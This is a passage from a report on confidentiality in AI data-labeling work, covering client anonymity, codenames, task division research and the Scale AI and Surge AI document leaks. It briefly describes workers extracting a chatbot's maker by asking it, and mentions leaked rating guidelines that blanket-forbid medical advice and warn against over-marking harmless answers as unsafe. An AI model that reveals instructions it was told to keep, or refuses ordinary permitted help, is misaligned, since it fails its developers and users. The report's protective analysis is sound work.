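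Workers can try to identify the client by asking the model. Anna, in Texas, was one of 1,500 people in the Slack room of a project called Dolphin. When she asked Sparrow, the chatbot she was rating, what its purpose was, it gave her a link to the website of its developer, Google DeepMind. Several other workers identified the client by asking a model for its company's terms of service. Claru AI bans workers from trying to identify the client, so asking that question might break its contract.

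A lab can instruct its model not to identify itself, but the instruction is most likely to fail on red-teaming projects, where the vendor has hired people for their skill at getting models to break instructions. If the model does identify itself, the answer may be wrong, because a model trained on text from other companies' chatbots sometimes identifies itself as one of them.

The platform's software can also reveal the client. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found that the vendor Toloka's site showed which company had commissioned each task. These companies included NTechLab and Tevian, two Russian firms that make facial recognition software.

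### Testing a project's anonymity before launch

Most of these slips are easy to find in advance. A vendor and a lab could go through the following list together, because each will recognize clues that the other misses.

1. Pick the codename at random from a list of ordinary words. Do not number teams or batches in sequence where workers can see the numbers.
2. Search every file for the client's name, products, staff, email domains and internal tools. Include documents that the vendor wrote itself, like Surge AI's spreadsheet for its Anthropic work.
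3. Check by eye what a text search misses: screenshots, logos in slide templates, comments, earlier versions of the file, and the name of the file's author.
4. Compare the guidelines with whatever the client has published about its models, and reword close matches. Do this on a local copy, not by pasting the guidelines into a search engine or chatbot.
5. Ask the model who made it, what its purpose is and where its terms of service are. Try several languages, and ask again late in a long conversation. If it gives a name, instruct it to decline the question. Don't have it name another company, because the false answer could end up in the training data.
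6. Sign up as an ordinary worker and look at everything the account shows, including the task page, web links, calendar invitations, payment records and the profiles of people in the chat channel.
7. Give the finished project to ten people who know nothing about it. Let each work alone for an hour, then choose the client from five candidates, with a bonus for a right answer.

If testers guessed evenly among five candidates, they would average about two right answers out of ten and get five or more only about 3% of the time, so five correct answers would be good evidence that something in the project identifies the client. But people don't guess evenly. If the client is OpenAI, many testers may choose it because it is famous, so a second group should guess after seeing only the job advertisement. If that group does just as well, the project itself is probably not what identifies the client.

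Passing the test doesn't show that the project is anonymous. If one worker in a hundred would recognize the client, a group of ten testers will miss it about 90% of the time, while a project as large as Dolphin would have around 15 people who could tell the rest. The test catches obvious clues, but a lab should assume that a large workforce will find some of the others. The test also can't help where the task itself identifies the client, as with Instagram Reels, so in those cases the vendor may as well name the client.

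### What a codename does once workers know

Even after the whole Slack channel has worked out who the client is, a codename makes it harder for outsiders to search for the project. A reporter or rival who searches forums and LinkedIn profiles for a lab's name will not find people who wrote only that they had worked on Raven. Some of Mercor's workers are careful enough to use a second codename in public. *You Could Be Next* gives the example of calling Raven "Poe", which someone who knows the poem could probably decode but a search for "Raven" would miss.

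Almost every search result for "Pillbox Bratwurst" will be about the project, whereas most results for "Raven" are about birds. An unusual codename therefore makes it easier for a vendor to find leaks, but also for an outsider who knows the name to find everything workers have posted using it. An ordinary word is probably safer for a project that the lab badly wants to hide. Once a newspaper has printed a codename next to the client's name, readers can connect every old post that uses it to that client, and changing the codename protects only later posts.

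Codenames also reduce what a stray document reveals. Someone who finds a page of guidelines on a shared computer learns what the client wants, but may not learn who the client is. This is weak protection against an intruder who also takes the vendor's invoices.

### Work for an unknown user

The main objection to hiding clients is that workers cannot refuse work on moral grounds if they don't know who will use it. For example, The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had sent satellite images in October 2017 to CrowdFlower, a crowdwork company that later became Figure Eight. CrowdFlower's workers marked buildings, trees and other objects to teach Google's software to tell them apart. Google was developing the software for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to help Air Force analysts sort drone video and choose targets. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the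 workers did not know that Google or the military was involved. He said customers could show their names but mostly chose not to.

After Google's own employees found out about the project, several resigned, others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow had heard of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers. Some may not have minded, but those who didn't know they had worked on the project were in no position to object. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial.

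The evidence about the Australian vendor Appen is less direct. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), by reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, documents $17 million in contracts between Appen and US military agencies from 2005 to 2020. Two of the contracts mention Somali, and another, worth $145,000, concerned the Rivet Joint spy plane. Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen while living in a refugee camp in Kenya. He and his friends used to ask one another what the work was for, and Appen's platform hid even the project manager's name.

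The reporters could not tie Ismail's transcripts, or any other named worker's project, to a military contract, and they do not know how the military used the data it bought. The headline and some later retellings therefore go beyond the evidence. But the objection doesn't depend on proving the link, because Ismail cannot find out whether he helped an army that was fighting in the country he had left. Some of the people above him didn't know either. A former Appen manager who ran teams of Somali workers recalled that one project made him feel "part of a war somewhere" and that he could get no further answers about it.

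Clients have legitimate reasons for this secrecy. Labs worry about rivals, and rules on classified information may bind a military client. Raters who know whose model they are grading may also favor it or mark it down. People in many trades don't know where their work ends up; someone who makes ball bearings, for example, cannot tell whether they will go into a tractor or a tank.

That comparison fails when workers sell images of themselves or their families. Dias found one project that paid $25 in the United States and $7 in India for photos and videos of people's identity documents, and another that bought pictures of children. Neither said who would receive the material. Sellers cannot judge the risk of sharing a photo of their passport without knowing who will get it.

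Secrecy also has commercial uses that have little to do with rivals. In *You Could Be Next*, Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, says silence gives labs "pricing power" because workers who can't prove what they have done can't charge for their experience. One Mercor agreement allows a worker to claim only to have improved models "for a top AI lab". Clients may also fear that some workers would refuse the work if they knew who it was for, in which case secrecy denies those workers that choice.

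### Saying what the work is for, but not whom

A vendor could tell workers what kind of use the client intends without naming the client. Kauffman (2026) proposes something like this in *Done Data Work?*, after her experience on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. A requester called GeoHIVE had paid her to find whales, cranes and tortoises in aerial images. Several years later, GeoHIVE asked her to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and tire tracks in a desert. She did a few, felt sick about it and stopped. She and other workers then discovered that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar, a satellite company with US defense and homeland security contracts.

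Kauffman accepts that some work is classified. But platforms already ask workers dozens of questions and use the answers to decide which tasks each person sees. She argues that if a box about not owning an iPhone can exclude her from a task, another box could exclude her from work on weapons or surveillance.

A description of a client's product and customers can tell workers more than the client's name. Kauffman knew the name GeoHIVE for years and it told her nothing. Toloka's site showed the names NTechLab and Tevian, but GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* reports that the workers did not know they were helping to build systems used to suppress dissent in Russia. A description such as "facial recognition, for customers that include police forces" would have told them more than either name.

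A task description has to cover what the work will be used for as well as the task itself. Figure Eight's workers usually got a reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product so that machines could recognize it. A similar explanation about buildings would have been true of Project Maven, but it would not have helped anyone with doubts about drone strikes.

EU data protection law already requires something similar for workers' personal data. A company that collects it must state its purposes and at least the categories of recipient. Since a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a person who asks can usually get the recipients' names. A worker in Dublin whose vendor had passed a résumé or a selfie to a lab might therefore be able to identify the lab, even if the project had a codename.

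Labs would have difficulty labeling projects by use because their models have so many uses. A company that trains software to find vehicles in aerial images can simply say so, but a lab that pays for chemistry questions is improving a general model, which it may sell to schools, drug companies and a defense ministry. An honest label would have to say that the uses may include military ones. That would be true of most of the lab's projects, so a worker who ticked Kauffman's box might have little work left. Resale causes a similar problem. Appen built up a catalog of speech recordings and sold them to various buyers, so a description that was accurate when a worker made a recording could be false a few years later unless the sales contract restricted the use.

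A vendor could still let workers opt out where the use is narrow and known: weapons, surveillance, policing, sexual material, and anything that collects the worker's own image. The client would state the category when it placed the order, and the vendor would promise not to reduce other work for people who opted out. A rival might learn that somebody was buying data for surveillance, but not who. The vendor would lose almost nothing if only 3% of workers opted out, but if 60% did, the work would cost more, because many of the people who now do it would have refused had they known what it was for.

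## Dividing tasks so that no worker sees the whole

A worker who never learns the client's name can still copy the prompts and guidelines, so vendors also divide the work to limit how much any one worker sees. This can hide a lot when the work is simple labeling. In an interview for Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*, Dzieza said that tasks are often too small for workers to tell what they are training a model to do, beyond something like recognizing clothing.

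### Ways to divide the work

Cutting an item into pieces keeps each worker from seeing the whole. ScaleHub, which digitizes paper forms, says its software reads a form, cuts the scan into snippets and shows a person one snippet next to the software's reading of it. Someone who checks a date of birth doesn't see whose it is. This works well for forms because most boxes make sense on their own. It doesn't protect against an intruder at the vendor, which still holds the complete form.

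Separating writing from review keeps writers from seeing one another's work. On Katya's first Mercor project, each task took hours and then went to other workers for checking, 凤凰网 reports. A writer saw a whole task but had no need to see anyone else's. Reviewers see far more. If a task takes three hours to write and twenty minutes to review, one full-time reviewer reads the output of nine writers, so reviewers pose the greatest confidentiality risk to a vendor that separates the two jobs.

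A vendor can also give each team only its part of the guidelines. The team that grades answers about weapons would get the pages on weapons but not those on medical advice. Ordinary workers then don't see the lab's whole policy, though trainers and managers who answer questions from several teams still do. This separation weakens when workers change teams. A data worker who wrote for The Spinoff described months of transfers between teams and projects, and someone who passes through four of ten teams may have read 40% of the guidelines. Separating teams in the vendor's chat software also doesn't stop workers who know each other from talking elsewhere. When the company shut off a colleague's Slack account, another worker had her phone number, and the group continued by text.

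Masking covers names, faces or account numbers before a worker opens the item. It hides the user's identity from the worker, but the lab and sometimes the vendor keep the original. OpenAI's imperfect filter for Project Lily is an example.

A vendor can cap the number of items one account can open. If a project has 20,000 prompts and each account can open 500, a stolen password exposes at most 2.5% of them. The cap has to be high enough for the fastest honest workers, and someone who controls several accounts can get around it.

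### When smaller pieces are safer

Dividing work makes each leak smaller but leaks more likely. Suppose, as before, that each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking what they see. If one person handles a ten-page document, the chance that all ten pages get out is 0.1%. If ten people handle a page each, the chance that something gets out is about 1%, but a leak will probably expose only one page. The average loss is a hundredth of a page either way. Division therefore helps only if a page on its own is worth less to a rival than a tenth of the whole document's value.

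Whether dividing a task protects the material depends on what the material is. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) distinguishes three threats. Exposure occurs when any viewing does harm, as with an intimate photograph. The harm grows with each viewer, so the best protection is to use as few viewers as possible. Exploitation requires a dishonest viewer, such as one who copies a credit card number. Reconstruction means combining pieces that are harmless alone. The paper's example is that a ZIP code, a gender and a date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States. Division is most useful against reconstruction, where the harm grows faster than the number of pieces. Rubrics and guidelines seem to belong mostly in this group, since a rival learns very little from one criterion.

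Lasecki and colleagues also tested how readily workers would pass material on. They posted two five-cent jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk under different names. One job was to type out the text in an image, and the other was to do the first job and report back. When workers only had to click "done" to report back, 73.8% finished. When they had to hand over the details of an obviously fake credit card, 62.1% did, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the card looked real, 32.8% still did. In a follow-up on payment, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), the same researchers again found about a third of workers willing to pass information on.

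This is far above the 0.1% used in the examples so far, but it measures what workers do when somebody asks and pays them, not how often they leak unprompted. Strangers doing five-cent jobs also have less to lose than a contractor on $80 an hour. Still, a rival could try the same trick on a lab's workers with a job advertisement that asks applicants for a sample of their rubrics. Some workers in the study contacted the researchers about the suspicious request. Lasecki and colleagues suggest showing new material to such workers first, and opening it to everyone else only after they have checked it for anything sensitive.

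### How small the pieces can be

Each piece has to be large enough for the worker to do the task but too small to reveal the secret. In *Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing*, Kajino, Baba and Kashima (2014) looked for that size using 500 photographs of people doing one of ten activities, such as cooking, fishing or running. The task was to mark people's heads, and the secret was the activity. They scaled the photographs to fit within 500 by 500 pixels and cut them into squares with sides of 50 to 300 pixels. Some workers marked the heads, while others saw a square containing a head and guessed the activity from a list of the ten.

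To measure the leak, Kajino and colleagues used the mutual information between the piece I and the secret S:

average over pieces of KL( p(S | I) ‖ p(S) ).

Here p(S) is how often workers guess each activity overall, p(S | I) is how often they guess it after seeing a particular piece, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If workers make the same guesses whichever piece they see, the leak is zero. If they guess ten activities equally often overall, but all make the same guess after seeing any given piece, the leak is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. They used the same kind of divergence to measure how much worse the head-marking was than when workers saw the whole photograph.

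Making the squares larger than 100 pixels hardly improved the head-marking but kept increasing the leak, so about 100 pixels was the best size for this task. A lab could run a similar pilot on its own material, but it might want a different measure of leakage. Kajino and colleagues count a consistent wrong guess as a leak because false beliefs about a person can hurt them too, whereas a lab has less to fear from a rival who guesses wrong.

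Dividing a task protects a secret when a small piece is enough to do the work but not to reveal the secret. A small square of a photograph can show a whole head but usually not a whole activity. Kajino and colleagues expect the same to hold for transcribing a meeting a few words at a time, where the secret is the meeting's topic. But the pieces have to overlap so that each head or word appears whole in at least one of them. In their experiment the squares overlapped by half, so most parts of a photograph were each seen by four workers.

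*CrowdMask* (Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) tested this by dividing a face into segments. Workers who saw the whole face picked the person out of a line-up of six about 60% of the time. Those who saw one of three segments did so 13% of the time, and those who saw one of sixteen, 7.9%. Random guessing would give about 17%, so the segments did not help workers identify the person, though the test used only one person's face.

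Kaur and colleagues then used small pieces to decide what to mask. Workers first see the smallest segments and mark anything sensitive, software covers it, and new workers see larger segments with the covers already in place. On four test images, this caught 94.8% of the sensitive segments, compared with 62.0% when workers saw only the smallest ones. Only 38.2% of what it masked was sensitive. Requiring 80% of workers to agree before masking a segment, instead of half, masked fewer harmless segments but reduced the share of sensitive ones caught to 66.5%. People could still answer 90% of simple questions about three of the masked images. The researchers estimated that masking would cost about $1 an image if workers earned the US minimum wage, so a lab with 100,000 images would spend about $100,000 on masking, in addition to the cost of labeling.

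In another of their tests, workers who saw one segment were good at predicting whether the next one held something sensitive. Kaur and colleagues wanted to use these predictions to save money, but they also show a weakness in dividing tasks. Workers can partly infer what a vendor has hidden from them, for example by working out where a face is from a visible collar.

### Putting a document back together

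Kajino and colleagues assumed in their experiment that workers don't share what they see, then worked out the risk if some do. Suppose a vendor cuts a document into n pieces and gives each to a different worker, chosen at random from a pool of N, of whom J share everything. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the chance that the group gets at least two pieces is

1 − [C(N − J, n) + J × C(N − J, n − 1)] / C(N, n).

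The first term in the brackets counts the assignments that give the group no pieces, and the second counts those that give it exactly one. Kajino and colleagues call the risk negligible when the pool is large compared with the group. With ten pieces and 20 sharers, the risk is about 0.4% in a pool of 2,000 but 26% in a pool of 200.

In that smaller pool, each piece has a one in ten chance of reaching the group, so the group sees one of the ten pieces on average. But individual workers make mistakes, so vendors often give the same piece to several workers and take the majority answer. With three workers per piece, the chance that all three are outside the group is 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198, or about 73%. The group therefore has about a 27% chance of seeing each piece, and sees 2.7 of the ten on average.

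The table shows what the vendor gets in return, assuming that each piece comes with a yes-or-no question, that each worker answers correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that the vendor draws new workers at random for each piece.

| Workers per piece | Pieces the group expects to see | Chance that it sees two or more | Chance that all ten answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
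| 1 | 1.0 | 26% | 35% |
| 2, plus a third if they disagree | 2.1 | 64% | 75% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 96% | 92% |

With three workers instead of one, a document is more than twice as likely to be fully correct, but the group is three times as likely to see two or more pieces. Calling a third worker only when the first two disagree is as accurate as always using three, because two matching answers make a majority. It also costs less and shows the document to fewer people, so there is little reason to always use three unless speed matters.

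Lasecki and colleagues considered the same trade-off for a hypothetical user who valued a correct answer and privacy equally, and found that 11 workers were best. A user who valued privacy more would want fewer.

A group of 20 is also a fairly conservative assumption. If a third of the pool passed material on, as the Mechanical Turk workers did, there would be 66 sharers. On average, they would together see 3.3 pieces if each piece went to one worker and 7.0 if each went to three.

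Even so, division protects single documents quite well. With three workers per piece, the chance that 20 sharers see all ten pieces of a given document is about two in a million. Division does much less to hide what a whole project's documents are about and what the lab is asking about them. Over 1,000 such documents, even with only one worker per piece, the group would see about 1,000 pieces, which is almost certainly enough to learn both.

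### Choosing who gets which piece

The calculation assumes that the vendor assigns pieces at random, but the vendor can do better. *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks* (Celis, Reddy and colleagues, 2016) defines functions that measure how much private information an assignment leaks, then compares three ways of assigning pieces. If the requester decides who gets what (PUSH), the paper's method leaks nothing by this measure. If workers choose for themselves (PULL), some information leaks, within bounds that the paper proves. If both sides have some say (Tug of War), less leaks than under PULL, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of tasks, even when workers collude. On simulated and real networks of colluding workers, the methods did better than the proofs guaranteed.

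Control over assignment is valuable because a vendor can use it to keep workers from combining pieces of a document. Suppose the 20 sharers in the example are all friends in one city. If the vendor gave everyone in that city only the third piece of each document, they could not reconstruct any of the documents. On an open marketplace, a group can pick every piece of the document it wants. But when the vendor assigns every task, workers can't choose the ones they like and are good at.

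The vendor also has to know who the friends are. *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) proposes estimating from workers' answers how likely each pair is to collude, then choosing workers accordingly. Shared mistakes are the obvious sign. If two people working independently each get 10% of questions wrong, and every question has four equally likely wrong answers, they should give the same wrong answer about once in 400 questions. Two workers who do so 20 times in 500 are probably copying. This check would catch people who share answers to save effort, but it would miss two friends who answer honestly and send each other screenshots, which is more worrying for confidentiality.

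### Adding noise and splitting questions

A vendor can also distort an item instead of dividing it. In *Privacy and reliability in crowdsourcing service delivery*, Varshney (2012) proposed changing each small task at random and combining several workers' answers to make up for the distortion. The paper derives thresholds for privacy loss when workers collude and shows how privacy, reliability and cost trade off.

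Adding random noise to an image shows how preventing workers from pooling what they see can conflict with correcting their errors. If each worker gets a copy with different noise, nine workers who compare copies can average them and cut the noise to a third. The vendor can prevent this by giving everyone the same noisy copy, but then the noise is likely to mislead them all in the same way, and a majority vote won't correct the error.

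Kaur and colleagues object that noise often destroys what the worker needs, such as the print on a medicine label. Noise suits tasks in which noticing something is easier than recognizing it. *IntoFocus*, a system described in *Privacy-Preserving Face Redaction Using Crowdsourcing*, blurs photographs so that workers can find the faces to cover but can't tell whose they are. Its design draws on an experiment on the blur levels at which people could detect and identify faces.

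Varshney and two co-authors later combined noise with error-correcting codes in *Assuring privacy and reliability in crowdsourcing with coding* (2014). These codes add extra answers to a set of simple questions in a pattern that lets the vendor correct mistakes. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (2013) applies such codes to sorting items into categories.

Suppose a lab wants to sort users' conversations into shopping, medicine, law and software. Two yes-or-no questions are enough: "Is it about law or software?" and "Is it about medicine or software?" If two workers answer one each and are right 90% of the time, the lab gets the right category 81% of the time. Now let it put each question to two workers and ask a fifth, "Is it about medicine or law?" The correct answers for each category are:

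| Category | Law or software? (two workers) | Medicine or software? (two workers) | Medicine or law? (one worker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | no, no | no, no | no |
| Medicine | no, no | yes, yes | yes |
| Law | yes, yes | no, no | yes |
| Software | yes, yes | yes, yes | no |

Any two rows differ in at least three answers. If one worker makes a mistake, the right row is still the closest match, so the lab now gets the right category at least 92% of the time. Each worker knows of only two of the four categories, which hides the lab's scheme for sorting conversations. But five people have read the user's conversation instead of two, so splitting the question is a poor choice when the user's privacy matters most. It also works less well if workers tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they looked up the answer in the same place.

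### Work that one person must see whole

All these methods need a task that a worker can do without seeing the rest of the item, and much of the work labs now buy cannot be done that way. To write a rubric for a legal memo on whether a tenant can break a lease, a lawyer needs the lease, the facts, the state's law and a good idea of the right answer. If ten lawyers each saw only one page, each could write a criterion, but none could write one that checks whether the conclusion follows from the facts, and nobody would notice if two criteria rewarded the same point.

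Long coding tasks have the same problem, since a bug may come from a function in one file and a setting in another. Tests of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, have it too. Whether the agent was wrong to delete a file at step 14 may depend on what it read at step 3. In all three cases, the expert needs the same material that the lab wants to hide. A vendor can replace a real client's name with an invented one, which protects the client but leaves the rubric just as useful to a rival.

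Data work of this kind is clearly common, though nobody seems to have published what share of the total it makes up. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who do this work include corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A Mercor listing on AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 an hour to someone who will both design and review tests based on real mineral exploration data. Perhaps the job combines both tasks because few people are qualified to do either.

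Demand for people to write test questions will probably grow. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* looked at 29 public tests of AI agents and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. Five of the seven law occupations met that threshold, compared with 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Labs that want to test models on the remaining occupations will need people from those occupations to write the questions.

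A vendor can divide a collection of expert tasks among workers even if it can't divide each task. Suppose a project needs 1,000 legal tasks. If 100 lawyers write ten each, no writer sees more than 1% of them. If the vendor then hires ten reviewers to split the tasks, each reviewer sees 10%. It could instead have each of the 100 lawyers review ten tasks written by others, so that nobody sees more than 2%. Each task would still have only two readers, whereas a document split into ten pieces, with three workers per piece, involves 30 readings. The lawyers would need training as reviewers, and some might review leniently because their colleagues will later review them.

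The vendor can also withhold information the lawyers don't need for their own tasks, such as the model's scores on other lawyers' tasks. Dividing the work this way is practical in law because there are many lawyers. If a vendor can find only five geophysicists who know mineral exploration, at least one of them has to write at least a fifth of the tasks.

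## Giving thousands of workers access to instructions

Every worker has to read the instructions for their part of the work, however finely the vendor divides it. The instructions often change during a project because the lab revises a rule or a worker asks about a case nobody had thought of. Emailing a new copy each time would leave people following different versions, so it is easier to keep the guidelines in one online document that all the workers can open. The vendor then has to decide how to give them access while keeping other people out.

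### A link or a list of names

In Google Docs and similar programs, the owner of a file can let anyone who has its web address open it. The address contains a long random string, so strangers can't guess it. It works like a password that every worker shares. The address normally doesn't expire, and anyone who has it can forward it. Visitors don't have to sign in, so the vendor may not know who they are.

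If anyone with the link can open the instructions, a manager can add a worker just by sending it. But the link still works after the worker leaves, and the manager can't shut out one person without moving everyone else to a new link. Suppose a project has 1,000 workers, and 50 leave and 50 join each working day. After 60 working days, 4,000 people have had the link, and 3,000 of them no longer work on the project. Closing the file to those 3,000 would stop them from reading later versions or going back for a copy after a dispute over pay. They could still repeat what they remember, though few people could leak 80 pages from memory.

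The vendor can instead give permission to named accounts. A forwarded link then won't work for anyone who isn't on the list, and the vendor can see who has access. But someone has to keep the list up to date. If a project has 20 files with separate lists, and 50 workers join and 50 leave each day, that means 2,000 changes a day. At 15 seconds each, they take more than eight hours, a full day's work for one person. New workers can't start until they're added, and those paid by the task earn nothing while they wait.

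Sharing files with groups removes most of this work. The vendor shares each file once with a group, such as the writers on one project, and afterwards changes only the group's membership. The same arrivals and departures then take 100 changes, or about 25 minutes. The system that assigns tasks can make these changes automatically, adding people when they qualify and removing them when their work ends. The vendor can also still share files by link. Google (2020) introduced links that open immediately for members of a chosen group and require anyone else to ask for permission, and Google (2021) made them generally available.

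With single sign-on, a worker uses one account to open the documents, the chat channels and the task site. When the worker leaves, the vendor disables that account, which ends access to all three. This works best if the vendor issues the accounts. A vendor can remove a worker's personal Gmail address from a group, but it can't disable the address, and it may have forgotten other files it shared with that address.

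| | Link open to anyone | Named people on each file | Groups with single sign-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker joins | Send the link | Add the worker to 20 files | Add the worker to one group |
| A worker leaves | Access continues | Remove the worker from 20 files | Disable one account |
| Somebody posts the link online | Anyone can read the file | Outsiders have to ask for permission | Outsiders have to ask for permission |
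| Labor for 50 arrivals and 50 departures a day | Almost none | About 8 hours | About 25 minutes |

A drawback of groups is that one mistake can open many files. If a vendor puts all its contractors in a single group, someone who shares a file with that group shares it with the contractors on every project. A vendor that has split its guidelines between teams also needs a group for each team, or every contractor will be able to read all the guidelines.

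### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI was using public Google Docs to run projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents, which contained thousands of pages of instructions, training data and other project material. Anyone with the links could open the documents, including some that Scale AI had marked confidential.

The documents included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. According to TechRepublic, these described faults in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble answering complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for addressing them. A rival could have used them to learn Bard's weaknesses and how Google was addressing them. But Google had renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024, so the manuals were probably more than a year old. Their age made them less useful to a rival, and it suggests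 that nobody had restricted access to them when the work ended.

The Meta files included labeled audio clips for teaching a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive the speech should be. The xAI files described at least ten projects. One of them, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts intended to improve conversation on a wide range of subjects. These are enough to show a rival what kinds of conversation xAI was working on, though a competent rival could probably write 700 of its own without much trouble.

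The worst exposure may have been of the workers themselves, who had to keep Scale AI's secrets. Strangers could read Scale AI spreadsheets that listed thousands of contractors' personal Gmail addresses, some beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was called "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Others recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned". A fraudster could have written to those people, pretended to be Scale AI and offered to restore their accounts.

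Strangers could also edit some of the files. Someone with a grudge could have changed a colleague's label to "cheating". A rival or prankster could have changed a guideline, and workers who followed it would have produced bad training data until somebody noticed. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a file, so a vendor can undo such a change but can't easily repair the answers workers have already written.

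Five current and former contractors told Business Insider that Scale AI used public documents widely. Contractors said it did so because managing permissions for each person would have slowed the work down. This is believable, since individual access lists take a lot of labor, but Scale AI could have given access to groups instead. Concern about speed also doesn't explain why the lists of suspected cheats were public, because ordinary workers did not need to open them and making them private would have slowed down at most a few managers.

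Two workers said they could still open documents from projects they had left. This is bound to happen with a public link, because nobody can revoke one person's access.

Business Insider found no sign of a break-in, so by this report's definitions the incident was a leak rather than a breach. That is limited reassurance, because a competitor who had obtained a link from a contractor could have read the file without breaking in or leaving a name.

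Earlier that month, Meta had agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI for $14.8 billion, according to *Scale AI used public Google Docs for confidential work with Meta, xAI* (2025). The deal had already given Google and xAI reason to wonder what Meta might see of their work, and the public documents meant that outsiders might have seen it too. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not reply.

### Closing everything at once

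Scale AI told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped all users from sharing documents publicly from the systems it managed. Outsiders rarely see a large vendor suddenly add a control to documents that people are using. But nobody has published output figures for this case, so the number of hours or tasks that Scale AI lost is unknown.

By a rough calculation, a sudden lockdown could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost work. Suppose 5,000 workers each lose access to four files they need, and the vendor has not set up access groups. The workers send 20,000 requests. Ten managers who spend 15 seconds on each request would need a little over eight hours to clear them. If workers wait half that time on average, they lose about 20,000 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that is $400,000 of work, and if the vendor pays by the task, the workers bear most of the loss. If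 the vendor had set up groups beforehand, most workers might not have noticed the change.

Even with output figures for Scale AI, it would be hard to separate the effect of the lockdown from that of losing customers. Metz reported six days before TechRepublic's article that OpenAI was already withdrawing, and Reuters had reported that Google and Microsoft were backing away too, so output might have fallen that summer even without the lockdown. Scale AI could get a better estimate from its own records by comparing projects that relied on public links with similar projects that didn't. If the number of completed tasks fell 30% from the week before the lockdown to the week after on projects that relied on public links, and 10% on the others, the lockdown would probably account for about 20 percentage points of the 30% fall.

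A vendor that no reporter has contacted yet can make the change more gradually. It can first create the groups, fill them from the list of people currently paid for each project, and give them access while the old links still work. It can then turn off the links on one small project and count the workers who lose access. If 5% do, it should fix the lists before moving on to a project with 5,000 people, where the same rate would lock out 250. It should switch each larger project at a quiet hour, with someone available to give access to workers missing from the lists.

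Lists of workers and any document that strangers can edit should be closed the same day, without waiting for this, and hardly anyone's work depends on their being public. If outsiders already have the links to a lab's guidelines, the vendor has to weigh a day's lost work against another day of exposure. It should probably close guidelines that are still in use at once, but old ones that have been open for a year are less urgent.

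### Two exposures at Surge AI

A month later, reporters found open files at Surge AI, one of Scale AI's main competitors. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reports that the first, the safety guidelines described earlier, was an 83-page Google Doc titled "Updated Safety Guidance" that anyone with the link could open. Surge AI took it down after Inc. asked about it.

The document's introduction told workers that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and that workers who kept marking harmless answers as unsafe might be "overthinking it". A rival could therefore see both the current rules and the direction in which they were changing. The introduction also casts more doubt on Surge AI's statement that the document was purely for internal research, since it advises workers on how to grade. The rules still forbade all medical advice and required the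 chatbot to send the user to a professional. Workers were to mark claims about AI taking over the world "Unrelated to Safety".

Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that the leaked document challenged the idea that annotators are unskilled. They had to judge, for instance, whether a question came from curiosity or from a wish to do harm. Workers who can't show anyone their guidelines have trouble showing that their work takes skill, so the leak may have helped them.

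Access controls failed to prevent the leak, but it did less damage to any one lab because the guidelines left out the name of the client whose chatbot they were for. Inc. named Google and OpenAI as customers of Surge AI but did not connect the guidelines to either. Futurism's retelling mentioned Anthropic's Claude, but only as an example of the models that Surge AI's contractors train.

Later in July, Business Insider reported on a second exposure, and this time the report named the lab. The exposed file was a spreadsheet of websites for Surge AI's work on Anthropic's models, one of many files about that work in Google Drive that anyone with the link could open. It listed more than 120 permitted sites and over 50 forbidden ones, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The forbidden sites included those of The Wall Street Journal, Stanford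 University and the publisher Wiley.

This list probably interested publishers' lawyers more than rival labs. Tom's Guide suspected that the bans were related to licensing or copyright, and noted that Reddit, one of the banned sites, had sued Anthropic over its use of data. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, whose sites were permitted, told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their material for training. Using a site without an agreement isn't necessarily unlawful, but a lab would not want the press to raise the question.

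Anthropic told Business Insider that this was how it learned of the list, that it had been unaware of it until that day, and that it could not confirm what was in it. Surge AI declined to comment on that point. Anthropic's account is plausible, even though it had an obvious reason to distance itself from a document that raised copyright questions. Vendors' staff write many files to help workers apply a lab's instructions, and the lab may never see most of them.

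A lab can protect its own guidelines carefully and still lose much of their content through workers' notes. A trainer at the vendor may condense a 60-page manual into two pages of tips, which a rival could read more quickly than the original. If the lab doesn't know the file exists, it can't check the sharing settings or correct anything the trainer has misunderstood.

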